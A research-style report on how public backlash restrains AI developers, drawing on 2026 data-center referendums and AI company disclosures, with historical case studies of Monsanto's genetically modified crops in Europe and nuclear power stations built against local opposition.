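# Public backlash as a constraint on coercive or frightening AI development strategies

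## What backlash is and how it restrains a developer

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Five weeks later, US voters decided 45 local ballot measures on data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, found that only one result favored the industry.

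Backlash is organized or widespread opposition that a developer's conduct or product provokes and that makes the developer lose money, time, staff or freedom to operate. Public distrust of AI, such as a survey might show, becomes backlash only when somebody acts on it and the company suffers such a loss. Developers of genetically modified crops, nuclear power and ride-hailing apps all met some form of backlash, with very different results. AI companies and governments could now pursue strategies that would frighten people or take choices away from them. Forecasting which of these strategies they will pursue requires judging how much the fear of a public reaction restrains them.

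Fear-inducing messaging means public statements by a developer that its technology may cause grave harm, whether the developer means to warn people, sell something or pressure a government. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave an unusual example in October 2026 in its prospectus, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

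A coercive tactic is one that removes other people's practical power to refuse, such as choosing a site in secret, defying rules, threatening to sue or getting local law overridden. In July 2025, the mayors of Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 940 people, and nearby Fargo signed nondisclosure agreements with the data center builder Applied Digital. Harwood residents learned of the 160-acre project about three weeks before construction began that September, according to Michael Swartz, a software developer who led the opposition. Applied Digital told Rogelberg that it holds far more public meetings than the law requires, but by Swartz's account residents had only those three weeks to organize before construction began.

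A company can keep a secret by itself, but other coercive steps need a government to act on its behalf. The chief example is preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules. According to *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, the US Congress was considering a bill in May 2025 to preempt state regulation of AI and halt its enforcement for ten years. A company that hides its plans from a town may still need a permit from the town council, which can refuse. Once a higher level of government has taken that power from the council, opponents have to win in a legislature or a court, which is slower and farther from home.

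States also coerce developers. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic may lose customers over that dispute, much as it would in a boycott, but the dispute began with a government and is little evidence of what the public will tolerate.

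### The channels

A channel is a route by which opposition imposes costs. The speeds below are rough, and each has exceptions.

| Channel | Who acts | What it costs the developer | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | Zoning boards, councils and licensing agencies, with residents pressing them | Delay, redesign or loss of the site | Weeks to months, mostly before building starts |
| Elections | Voters, candidates and ballot campaigners | Local bans; hostile officials | Months to years, on a fixed calendar |
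| Law | Legislatures and regulators | Compliance work, fines, limits on the product, or a moratorium (a temporary ban) | Usually years; a local moratorium can take weeks |
| Courts | Injured people, advocacy groups, attorneys general | Legal fees, damages, orders to stop | Years to a final ruling; days or weeks to an emergency order |
| Customers | Users and business buyers | Lost sales, tougher contract terms | Days for a consumer app, months for a large contract |
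| Staff | Employees, unions, recruits who stay away | Lost skills, leaks, abandoned contracts | Days to months |
| Sabotage | Individuals and small groups | Repairs, guards, frightened staff | At once, often without warning |

Customers and staff can both protest by leaving, which is called exit. Sabotage means deliberately damaging or obstructing a technology, its sites or its use.

People choose different ways to push back, depending largely on what has happened to them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) traced 43 disputes in which people made explicit demands of those who build, use or govern AI systems. People whom a system had harmed directly usually complained or sued. Public-interest groups used class actions, regulators and media campaigns to address harms spread too widely for a single plaintiff to pursue. Employees and professional bodies often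 acted before any harm had occurred, through boycotts and dissent inside the company. Regulators had less power than their formal authority suggests. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, has not complied with fines under European privacy law, and the EU has little power over a firm with no establishment or assets there.

Elections take time even when opponents organize quickly. Swartz and his neighbors in Harwood formed a group and, by January 2026, had drafted an amendment to the town's charter requiring independent reviews and public hearings for industrial projects. The vote came in November, fourteen months after construction began on a site due to be fully running in 2027. Although the developer had begun in secrecy, voters rejected the amendment 325 to 105, giving the industry its only win among the 45 measures.

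Frightening public statements can also hurt a developer in court. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation." After an accident, a plaintiff could cite years of warnings as proof that the company knew of the danger. Backlash can also turn violent. In August 2026, Gizmodo mentioned reports of several incidents involving gunshots, and at least one Molotov cocktail, in the opposition to AI and data centers.

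### Why disapproval alone costs little

In the spring of 2025, a large majority of Americans were worried about AI, but their worries did almost nothing to restrain the industry. A Brookings commentary cited a survey in which 72% of US adults had concerns, and described an industry at the height of its influence. President Trump had repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress for regulation in 2023, but returned in May 2025 to argue that it was unnecessary.

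AI at first lacked salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act, as distinct from which side they take. A person can dislike AI and still choose a senator based on the price of groceries. In 2025, technology barely registered when pollsters asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. But by November 2026, more than half of midterm voters in one nationwide poll called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote, according to *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026). Because the finding combines AI and data centers, it doesn't show which of them voters were angry about.

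Even when an issue is salient, people still need to organize. By his own account, Swartz went to a council meeting and was not allowed to speak; the town had nothing to vote on until he had found other residents and they had given the campaign a name and a legal text.

Organized opponents also need a veto point, which is a decision, such as a zoning vote or a license, at which they can stop a project. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% of voters opposed having the city council approve AI data centers, but the referendum was advisory, so the council kept the decision and the vote blocked nothing. Council members do now know what their voters think, which gives opponents some leverage at the next election.

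Veto points also determine which part of an industry faces pressure. Betz (2026) reported in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters who restricted data centers in 2026 talked about electricity bills, land use and local control. Towns can vote on a building but not on whether a company may train a more powerful model, so a person who fears the model and a person who fears the power bill may both oppose the same substation. Forecasters should therefore expect opposition to target whatever part of a developer's plans somebody has the authority to refuse, even if another part is more dangerous.

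Often a trigger event (an accident, a revelation or an unpopular decision) turns existing unease into action. A Brookings commentary describes a cycle in which advocates of a new technology promise wide benefits, problems accumulate, the public demands action and policymakers regulate. It gives cars, television and the internet as examples, and also argues that distrust slows adoption. Eighteen months later, the political prediction seems to have held up better than the commercial one. Towns opposed data centers, but the number of people using AI passed a billion, so distrust may have slowed growth but did not stop it. The cycle also doesn't specify how long regulation takes, and the difference between two years and twenty matters a great deal to a company deciding what to do this year.

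Pi and colleagues found that disputes were shaped partly by what the institution thought it would gain or lose by giving way, and by whether it had a workable alternative to the contested system. An organization with a substitute can yield to modest pressure, while one that has committed its business to a single course will deny the harm, keep the system opaque, or offer a small concession and wait. They observed all three responses. Challengers' wins were often partial or reversible, and Pi and colleagues advise treating the effort to get a promise carried out as a separate fight.

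### Backlash that a developer expects

Anticipated backlash can change how a developer or government acts before any opposition appears. OpenAI was preparing its response to the November 2026 votes before election day. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI може перейменувати свої центри обробки даних на «кампуси обчислень штучного інтелекту»*, relayed an Axios report that the company planned a post-election publicity drive, including a proposal to rename data centers as AI compute campuses. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, expected AI to be the main issue in the 2028 presidential race. Two days after the vote, the company was promising to listen to communities, as Combs (2026) reported in *OpenAI promises to listen to communities on data centres after election result*.

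Amazon and Microsoft made a more substantial concession than giving up a name when they said they no longer use nondisclosure agreements in talks with local governments. They made the change during a loud public argument over data centers, so they were responding to opposition they had already met as well as opposition they feared, but they did not wait for the November votes.

Expecting backlash can also make a developer more coercive. A company that thinks a town will object has a reason to tell the town late, and secret siting is easiest to explain as a response to expected backlash. (Applied Digital says it chose Harwood for the cool climate, the energy supply and the business-friendly setting.) So a forecaster can't predict what a company will do just from knowing that it fears a public reaction.

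A developer may also decide to accept the backlash. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action." Companies have legal reasons to list every possible risk, so the sentence alone is weak evidence of worry. It is more telling that Anthropic repeated, in the same filing, the warnings about catastrophe that it expected to cause the trouble.

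### How dislike works without a veto

Some people who want AI development to slow down argue that public hostility can help in three ways, even where no one has a veto.

One way backlash restrains a developer is by making engineers and officials with doubts more likely to voice them, because the public seems ready to listen. Around 1900, American journalists who exposed the great business trusts drew on popular resentment and added to it, which made it easier for President Theodore Roosevelt to move against the trusts. Public support may encourage whistleblowers in the same way, but the evidence is thin. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, and Edward Snowden acted from strong convictions, and nobody can say how much the public mood also influenced them.

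Another is corporate lip service. Oil companies spent heavily on presenting themselves as green, BP with the slogan "Beyond Petroleum," and ExxonMobil began publishing climate risk reports in 2018 after years of pressure from investors. Such statements are easy to make, but activists, investors and regulators can later hold a company to them. OpenAI's use of the term "compute campuses" for its data centers is a similar case. *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them 'compute campuses'* (Sataua, 2026) quotes the brand strategist Allen Adamson as saying, "A campus implies a university, not a warehouse." BP went on selling oil, so a forecaster should not assume that a company has changed its plans because it has changed its language.

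The remaining mechanism is friction in law and regulation. City councils ban some uses of a technology, as San Francisco and Boston did with facial recognition by city agencies; attorneys general open investigations; and candidates in close races run against the industry. Even when a proposal fails, companies learn that another may follow, and they may spend more on safety, or at least on public relations. Public opinion works well through friction because it is much better at stopping things than at starting them. As of the end of 2026, this mechanism has the most evidence of the three.

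All three can backfire, as their proponents concede. Anger can produce badly drafted laws. Companies may advertise safety instead of practicing it, move sensitive work out of sight, or change the subject to a race with China. Crude attacks on AI may also lead some listeners to want it built faster and persuade others that talk of powerful AI is only salesmanship, so that they see no reason to restrain it.

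### The selection problem

People remember controversies in which the opposition was loud, and projects that went ahead despite some grumbling are rarely written about, so a list of well-known cases makes backlash look more common and more effective than it is. But when a company drops a plan because it expects an outcry, there is no news story and usually no public record, which leads outsiders to underestimate the influence of backlash. Nobody knows the size of either error, so there is no reason to assume that they cancel out.

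Careful research has the same difficulty. Pi and colleagues searched a database of AI incidents for words such as "protest," "lawsuit" and "strike," added disputes from earlier studies and the press, and narrowed 87 candidates to 43, favoring well-documented, high-impact cases. This method suited their aim of learning how disputes unfold, but it can't show what share of AI projects meet opposition or how likely opposition is to win. Their finding that victories are often partial is more reliable, because prominent cases should, if anything, overstate the challengers' success.

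For this reason, the eight cases below include some in which backlash failed, such as nuclear power stations built despite local objections. Including them offsets the bias toward well-publicized successes but doesn't account for plans that companies quietly abandoned. Evidence about those plans is indirect. It comes from internal documents released in lawsuits, the risks companies report to investors, and changes of practice such as the end of the nondisclosure agreements.

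## Monsanto and genetically modified crops in Europe

Monsanto, an American seed and chemical company, brought genetically modified crops to market in the mid-1990s. American farmers adopted them quickly. European supermarkets and governments had excluded most of them by the end of 1999, although no accident had hurt anyone. Monsanto presented its products as safe and useful, so the case is better evidence of how people respond to losing a choice than of how they respond to a developer that frightens them.

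### Soy without labels

Monsanto's first genetically modified food, a soybean that could survive the company's weedkiller Roundup, reached Europe in 1996. Spinwatch's *Selling a Revolution*, a critical history of Monsanto's public relations, describes an uproar. It argues that the company wanted to reassure the public so that it could sideline demands for labels and for keeping modified beans separate from ordinary ones. Because many processed foods contain soy, shoppers who objected had no practical way to avoid modified beans without labels, which makes the episode coercive whatever Monsanto intended. The mixing may not have been meant to deceive anyone, since Canadian growers did not separate their modified canola either.

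British shoppers were at first willing to buy some modified food. A tomato paste labeled as genetically modified sold well at Sainsbury's, a large supermarket chain. But by September 1999 the chain had declared that it would stop selling modified foods. Nettleton (1999), writing from the industry's side, concluded that the demand for labels had been a pretense and that campaigners wanted a ban. That may be true of the campaigners, but it doesn't explain why shoppers who had bought the paste would change their minds. Unlabeled soy may have turned them against all modified food.

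By June 1998 opponents thought they had lost. Four British government conservation agencies, worried about ecological damage, had called for a moratorium, and the agriculture minister Jeff Rooker had told them there was nothing he could do. Monbiot (1998), in *Counter Spun*, wrote that the British would go on eating modified food "whether we wanted it or not." People also feared undiscovered side effects. According to a UK Parliament study of the press in early 1999, one of the stories newspapers campaigned on was that of Árpád Pusztai, a scientist who had reported harm to rats fed modified potatoes. Monsanto was trying to calm these fears, which came from scientists, campaigners and newspapers.

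### The advertising campaign and the leaked polls

When Monsanto hired an advertising agency, the trade magazine Marketing Week warned in *Monsanto tackles a sceptical public* that reassurance might create fears in people who had none. The company still spent £1 million in the summer of 1998 on British press advertisements aimed at better-off people.

In November Greenpeace obtained and released Monsanto's private polling, apparently by Stan Greenberg, who had also polled for Bill Clinton and Tony Blair. The share of Britons who found modified ingredients unacceptable had risen from 38% in October 1997 to 51% in September 1998, according to BioWorld, though Farmers Weekly's *Public are against GM food, admits Monsanto study* (1998) gives the starting figure as 35%. The share with an extremely negative view rose from 20% to a third.

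The poll figures support a weaker conclusion than commentators' view that the campaign was a disaster. The Independent's *It's hard to swallow* puts opposition at 44% just before the advertisements ran. If all these figures come from one series, nearly half the rise came before the campaign. The advertisements failed to stop the rise, but the poll data are not enough to tell whether they sped it up.

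edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops* quotes at length from the memos that accompanied the polling. Telling people in focus groups that British food safety agencies had approved a seed made them like it less. In late September, Greenberg's team had also interviewed managers at six retail chains, including Tesco and Marks & Spencer. The retailers resented Monsanto for leaving them to win the public over, and they were open to a moratorium because it would take the pressure off them. Some gave the technology even odds of surviving the pressure groups.

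A few supermarket chains sold much of Britain's food, so their buyers could block modified food as effectively as regulators could by refusing a license. Campaigners could therefore succeed without persuading every shopper, as long as they made modified food more trouble than it was worth to the supermarkets. By the summer of 1999, the supermarkets were rejecting it.

### Seed that would not grow twice

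On March 3, 1998, the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a cotton and soybean breeder, received a patent on a way of altering a crop so that its seed would not germinate. Farmers could not grow a new crop from saved seed and would have to buy more. RAFI, a small campaign group later renamed ETC Group, emphasized this effect on farmers in *US Patent on New Genetic Technology Will Prevent Farmers from Saving Seed* (1998). The USDA called the technology a "technology protection system," but opponents soon named it "Terminator." That spring Monsanto announced plans to merge with Delta and Pine Land, and opponents made Monsanto their main target.

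Terminator, a sterile-seed technology, did more damage to Monsanto's reputation than most products on the market could have, though by Monsanto's own account it was at least five years from sale and might never work. India and Zimbabwe had effectively banned it by 1999. People objected to the power over farmers that it might one day give the company. One scholar quoted by Purdue News guessed that sterile seed offends a basic sense of what is right, and added that the name may have caused the backlash.

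By March 1999, opponents were also destroying trial crops, pulling up modified potatoes and corn in England and burning test plots of cotton in India (Meadows, 1999).

### What Monsanto gave up

In the summer of 1999 Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, addressed Monsanto's board. The foundation had put more than $100 million into public research on modified crops, and the directors expected a friendly talk. Conway told them to admit that they did not have all the answers, and to drop Terminator. Vidal (1999), in the Guardian, treats the meeting as the turning point, but investors were also putting pressure on the company. Monsanto's shares fell 35% in a year in which Wall Street rose 30%, and Deutsche Bank was advising clients to sell. Monsanto's earnings were still growing and reached $476 million in the first half of 1999, so investors were reacting to losses they expected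 in the future.

On October 4 Monsanto promised not to commercialize sterile seed. The wording of Shapiro's *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro To Rockefeller Foundation President* (1999) shows that the company gave up little. Monsanto did not yet own the Delta and Pine Land technology and called the technology's business value speculative. It also left itself free to use other "gene protection" methods, such as switching off only the valuable trait in saved seed. RAFI welcomed the pledge in *Terminator Terminated?* (1999) but attacked that exception.

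The same week, Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, spoke by video link to a Greenpeace conference in London. "We have irritated and antagonized more people than we have persuaded," he said, according to Maclean's *Genetically Modified Food Debate* (1999). Accused of bullying the public, he replied that if Monsanto was a bully, it was not a very successful one.

Public backlash had led Monsanto to change its tone and apologize, and had ended a speculative project, but the company had not changed its business and remained fully committed to modified crops.

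### How a few governments stopped approvals

The European Union approved a genetically modified product in October 1998 and then approved no more for years, though it never voted for a moratorium. Wüger explains the approval procedure in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* (2006). A company applied to one member state, and any other could object. A disputed application went to a committee of national representatives, where approval needed a large weighted majority, and then to the Council of national ministers. If the ministers could not agree within three months, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could approve the product alone. Even then, the country that received the application had to give its written consent, and in some cases it did not.

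In June 1999 Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would seek to suspend new approvals until the EU had rules on labeling and tracing genetically modified products. Their declaration, reproduced on the Danish site eu.dk (1999), cites "the need to restore public and market confidence." This is unusually direct evidence that governments were acting on public opinion. Britain, where Monsanto found the public hardest to persuade, did not join. Its environment minister told Parliament that the government doubted the legal basis for a suspension (Hansard, 1999).

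Five governments could obstruct the majority, but they could not stop the Commission from approving products. The Commission did not use this legal power for years, most likely because it expected a backlash if it forced unpopular food on unwilling countries.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained about the moratorium to the World Trade Organization, which set up a panel in August 2003. The panel found that the moratorium had run from June 1999, the month of the declaration, to August 2003, according to the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006), but Agence Europe dates it from 1998 to 2004. American industry groups estimated that US exporters lost about $300 million a year because of it. The EU lost the case in 2006, but by then it had new labeling rules and had started approving products again.

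### What Europeans thought

Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, asked about biotechnology six times between 1991 and 2005. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) reports that the share of people who expected biotechnology to improve life fell from 50% in 1991 to 41% in 1999, while the share who expected it to make things worse rose from 11% to 23%. Optimism about computers stayed high throughout, so Europeans had not turned against technology in general.

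The food figures below cover only people who held one of three consistent sets of views on whether modified food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. These people made up about half the sample in 2005.

| Support for modified food among people with settled views | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 80% | 70% | 74% | 74% |
| United Kingdom | 67% | 47% | 63% | 48% |
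| Germany | 56% | 49% | 48% | 30% |
| France | 54% | 35% | 30% | 29% |
| Greece | 49% | 19% | 24% | 12% |
| Austria | 31% | 30% | 47% | 25% |

By 2005 the share of Europeans who were optimistic about biotechnology in general had recovered to 52%, but only 27% agreed that genetically modified food should be encouraged. Because they saw a benefit in medical uses, they accepted ones they considered risky, but they saw little benefit in the food. Official approval and a lower price were among the least persuasive reasons for buying it, which fits the findings of Greenberg's focus groups seven years earlier.

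### How much was Monsanto's doing

Monsanto may simply have arrived at a bad time. In March 1996 the British government acknowledged that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably spread from cattle to people, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. Scandals over dioxins in Belgian poultry and sewage in French animal feed followed. Campaigners had been organizing against genetic engineering since the 1980s, so they were ready to mobilize against the soy and the patent. Reuters Events' *Monsanto was hit by a negative media frenzy in the UK* describes a "perfect storm" that would have hindered any company, though it also blames Monsanto for avoidable mistakes.

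The survey data partly support this explanation. Gaskell and colleagues' index of British optimism about biotechnology, which subtracts pessimists from optimists, fell from 47 in 1993 to 26 in 1996 and 5 in 1999. Half of that fall came before Monsanto had sold much in Europe. But the 1996 survey came months after the BSE announcement, and two-thirds of Britons with settled views still supported modified food. Support for the food itself fell sharply over the next three years, the period of the unlabeled soy, Terminator and the press campaigns.

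Monsanto's case rested on regulators' approval, and BSE seems to have made that approval count for little, or even against the company. Consumers' lack of choice then gave campaigners a specific grievance that people could understand without knowing any biology. Any estimate of how much each factor mattered is guesswork, but a developer with the same product, clear labels and no interest in sterile seed would probably have met a smaller and later backlash.

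### The same company in America

American shoppers had no labels either, and Monsanto was just as closely tied to Terminator there. Yet the United States, with about 1.4 times the EU's cropland, came to plant almost 600 times as much land with modified crops, according to The New Atlantis' *European and American Views on Genetically Modified Foods*. A lack of choice evidently does not cause a backlash unless people notice it, and most Americans did not. The Cultural Cognition Project, which studies how people perceive risk, argues that ordinary Americans have no real opinion on modified food and eat it in huge quantities.

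Differences in public opinion explain less than one might expect. In the 2005 surveys, 61% of Americans approved of genetically modified food under current or tighter rules, compared with 53% of Canadians and 45% of Europeans. Canadians rated it almost exactly as risky as Europeans did, yet by 1999 well over half of Canada's canola was modified. *Seeds, food and trade wars*, a comparison of American and European polls, calls the link between public opinion and the WTO dispute tenuous and points instead to organized interest groups. Veto points probably matter at least as much. Wüger observes that the EU gave its member states far more room to obstruct than a national system would give its provinces.

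The European backlash still affected American farms through trade. Vidal cites reports that US corn exports to the EU fell 96% in a year, and in 1999 the baby food makers Gerber and Heinz stopped using modified corn and soy. In May 2004 Monsanto dropped its modified spring wheat. Many American and Canadian farmers had feared that Europe and Japan would refuse to buy it, according to *Perceptions of Food That Are an Ocean Apart* (2004), a commentary in the Financial Times. Dropping the wheat was a larger concession than the sterile-seed pledge, because Monsanto had planned to sell the wheat.

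### European law in 2026

The EU still regulates crops like Monsanto's soy under the strict rules that grew out of the moratorium. These crops need a risk assessment, an authorization and a label, and member states may ban their cultivation. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the same law covered plants made with newer gene-editing methods.

In June 2026 the EU relaxed the rules for some of those plants. The new regulation covers targeted mutagenesis, which changes a plant's existing genes at chosen points, and cisgenesis, which gives a plant genes from others it could breed with. It came into force on July 16, 2026, but the European Commission says the old rules will apply until July 17, 2028.

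The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out the regulation's two categories. Plants with a few changes that ordinary breeding could have produced will be exempt from most of the older law. More heavily altered plants will still need authorization and labels, and countries may still ban growing them. Plants altered to tolerate weedkillers cannot qualify for the first category, so a gene-edited version of the 1996 soybean would need full authorization.

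The rules for the lighter category require labels on seed bags but not on food, so from 2028 European shoppers may again be buying genetically altered food that they can't identify.

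## Nuclear power stations built against local opposition

A supermarket could take Monsanto's soy off its shelves in a week, but neighbors of a nuclear power station have no such remedy once the reactor is running, so they need a way to block it before then. In the 1970s, governments and utilities in several countries pushed ahead with similar nuclear technology despite local opposition, with very different results. Comparing these cases helps separate the effect of public anger from the effect of the political system.

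### Wyhl, West Germany

The state of Baden-Württemberg first backed a nuclear power station at Breisach, on the upper Rhine. Local winegrowers feared that steam from the cooling towers would block the sun, and more than 65,000 people signed petitions. Engels (2003) recounts in *Geschichte und Heimat* that the government shelved the plan because a state election was coming. By July 1973 it had a replacement site in Wyhl, a village of 2,700 people whose mayor had volunteered it, hoping for jobs and tax revenue.

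The state was hardly a neutral judge, since it owned part of the utility, Badenwerk, and its premier, Hans Filbinger, sat on the utility's supervisory board. In January 1975 the villagers voted 55% to 43% to sell the land. Before the vote, they received letters threatening expropriation if they voted no, according to a case history from Swarthmore College.

Opponents occupied the site on February 18, the day after work began. Two days later police used water cannon to clear about 150 people. *Lokaler Protest* lists winegrowers, students, housewives, priests and doctors among them. On February 23 about 25,000 demonstrators retook the site, and the police left them there. The occupation lasted most of the year.

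Neighboring towns had also sued. In March 1975 a court in Freiburg withdrew the order that had let building continue during the lawsuit, because it doubted the state's claim that a delay would cause a power shortage. In 1977 the court banned construction over faults in the design. A higher court overturned the ban in 1982, but by then the state did not urgently need the electricity, and Filbinger's successor postponed the plant the next year. The Wyhl plant was never built, and the blackouts that Filbinger had warned would begin without it by the end of the 1970s did not happen.

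### Creys-Malville, France

Superphénix, at Creys-Malville near Lyon, was a fast breeder reactor, designed to produce more plutonium fuel than it consumed. The state utility EDF held 51% of the company that built it. About 20,000 people demonstrated there in July 1976. A year later, 40,000 to 60,000 came, and riot police met them. A police grenade killed Vital Michalon, a 31-year-old teacher. The government did not change its plans, and Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, judges that the French movement lost much of its credibility in that day's violence and never fully recovered.

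French opponents had almost no formal way to block a nuclear station. France had no atomic energy law, only regulations and decrees, so judges could review whether officials had followed procedure but had little basis for ruling on safety. Campaigners sued over more than fourteen planned stations between 1975 and 1981 and nearly always lost. An appeals court reversed one of their few victories within months. In 1982 an activist fired five rockets at an unfinished reactor, which damaged the building but did not stop construction.

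The reactor started up in 1986 and had repeated technical trouble. Lionel Jospin, who became prime minister in 1997 in a coalition with the Greens, announced that it would close. State auditors had put its cost at 60 billion francs. The election gave opponents what they wanted, but twenty years after the march and after the state had spent the money.

Even in France, force did not always overcome local opposition. In 1981 President Mitterrand's new government canceled the reactors planned at Plogoff in Brittany, where resistance was persistent and had deep local roots, but it left the national nuclear program largely unchanged.

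### Lemóniz, Spain

The utility Iberduero began work on a nuclear power station at Lemóniz, on the Basque coast, in 1972, when Spain was a dictatorship under Francisco Franco and open opposition to nuclear power was impossible. Opposition grew quickly after Franco died in 1975, and as many as 200,000 people marched in Bilbao in July 1977. Many Basques saw the station as a legacy of the dictatorship, so the dispute came to be about who ruled the Basque Country.

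ETA, an armed separatist group, then attacked the project with bombs that killed two workers at the plant in 1978 and a third in 1979. In 1981 ETA kidnapped the chief engineer, José María Ryan, demanded that the station be demolished, and murdered him. Huge crowds of Basques protested the killing. ETA shot another of the project's senior engineers, Ángel Pascual, in May 1982, and Iberduero suspended work.

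The Socialist Party won Spain's national election of October 1982, when opponents of new nuclear plants outnumbered supporters by about 20 points. Its 1983 energy plan imposed a moratorium and halted construction of five reactors, including the two nearly complete ones at Lemóniz. The murders probably help explain why Lemóniz was included, but the plan also halted reactors at sites where nobody had been killed. Spanish electricity customers paid compensation for the abandoned reactors until 2015, roughly €5.7 billion in all.

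### Shoreham, New York

The Long Island Lighting Company, or LILCO, started building at Shoreham in 1973. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That June about 18,000 people marched on Shoreham, and police arrested 571 of them for climbing the fence and occupying the grounds.

The accident mattered more because it changed the rules. Federal regulators began to require a workable emergency plan for the surrounding area before a reactor could run at full power, and such plans normally depended on local officials. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that it could not evacuate its residents safely and refused to take part. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county, but LILCO still finished the station.

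To get around the county's refusal, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its rules in 1987 so that a utility could submit its own emergency plan where local governments would not cooperate. In April 1989 it granted Shoreham a full-power license, but LILCO gave up the plant that same year, having run only low-power tests. The rule change had formally removed the county's veto, but LILCO could not afford to keep fighting New York State, which set its electricity rates and offered a deal that let it recover most of the plant's $6 billion cost from customers.

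### Kitschelt's explanation

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt (1986) tried to explain why similar anti-nuclear movements had such different effects in four democracies. He looked at each political system's openness to new demands through parties, the legislature and interest groups, and at its capacity to carry out policy. That capacity is greater where administration is centralized, the government has a strong hold over industry, and courts seldom interfere.

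| Country | Access for outsiders | Capacity to carry out policy | What he expected from protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Opponents work inside the system and policy changes |
| France | Closed | Strong | Confrontation, with little reform |
| United States | Open | Weak | Opponents gain new ways to take part, and policy stalls |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Confrontation mixed with lawsuits, and policy stalls |

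On this account, American and West German opponents of nuclear power had little chance of getting a new energy policy adopted but a good chance of obstructing the existing one, while a French government could ignore its opponents and keep building.

Creys-Malville fits Kitschelt's classification well, as does Shoreham, where county, state and federal governments worked against one another for six years. Wyhl fits on capacity, but Kriesi, in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, disputes the label "closed." He rates West Germany as fairly open because its federal structure and strong courts give outsiders several points of access, and residents near Wyhl used those courts. Kitschelt warned against overrating litigation, since no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a nuclear license. The outcome at Wyhl supports his warning, since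 the opponents lost on appeal, although the appeal had taken five years.

Spain, which is outside the comparison, is hard for the theory to explain. Its institutions were relatively closed, yet its nuclear policy changed within about a year of an election, and features that stay fixed for decades can't explain such a quick change. In *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, Rucht made the related criticism that the concept was too simple to account for the variety of groups and tactics even in France, West Germany and the United States.

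### Divided leaders

Kolb tested these ideas on eighteen countries, measuring the share of planned or existing reactors that each gave up before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Open institutions made no clear difference across all eighteen, but they mattered among the fourteen that had already committed to nuclear power, where opponents could do little except obstruct. The size of the protest movement predicted little by itself. Disagreement among political leaders had the strongest association with reactor cuts.

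That finding fits all four sites. France's main parties disagreed about who should own the nuclear industry but not about whether to have one. In West Germany, the governing parties split over nuclear power from 1976. The Spanish Socialists campaigned against it and won, and in New York a governor opposed the federal regulators. The finding is tentative because eighteen countries is a small sample and Kolb scored the disagreements himself. Protest may also have caused the splits, which would make them partly a result of backlash and not a separate explanation for its success.

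Opponents did best where construction had not started. Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway all dropped their plans, although their protest movements were only moderately strong. In August 1976 the Danish prime minister, Anker Jørgensen, learned from polls how unpopular nuclear power was and declared that Denmark would introduce it only with broad public support. His declaration is an unusually clear example of a politician responding to anticipated backlash. He could also give way at little cost, since Denmark had no half-built reactor to write off.

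Secrecy could help developers win a site but damage the industry. Kitschelt notes that in many local case studies, secretive decisions by political and business leaders reliably predicted protest. At Brokdorf, in northern Germany, the construction company moved its equipment in overnight and police sealed off the site before the authorities announced the permit in late 1976. Two weeks later, ten thousand demonstrators arrived and fought the police. The station opened in 1986, but the clashes put nuclear power at the top of the national agenda and helped break the consensus among the parties. West Germany issued no construction license for any nuclear station between July 1977 and July 1982.

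The effect of accidents also varied. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, counted protests reported in one national newspaper in each of four countries before and after Chernobyl. Protest surged in West Germany, rose modestly in Switzerland and hardly changed in France or the Netherlands. Fallout can't account for this. At Kehl, on the German bank of the Rhine, the authorities kept children off the grass, while across the bridge in Strasbourg French officials declared the lettuces harmless. The German movement was already campaigning against a nuclear fuel plant at Wackersdorf, and had drawn 80,000 people there less than a month before the accident. The Dutch government, with an election approaching, quickly postponed its decision on new reactors, which left opponents with little to protest against. A trigger event seems to increase protest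 most where people have already organized and have something specific to stop.

### Protest or cost

Many energy economists would object that this gives protesters too much credit. Utilities had good financial reasons to stop building, regardless of the protests. The planners behind Wyhl assumed that demand for electricity would grow by 7% a year, but growth slowed sharply after the oil crisis of 1973. American utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after that year, and new orders had nearly stopped before the Three Mile Island accident. Even France trimmed its program slightly in the early 1980s because it expected to have too much capacity.

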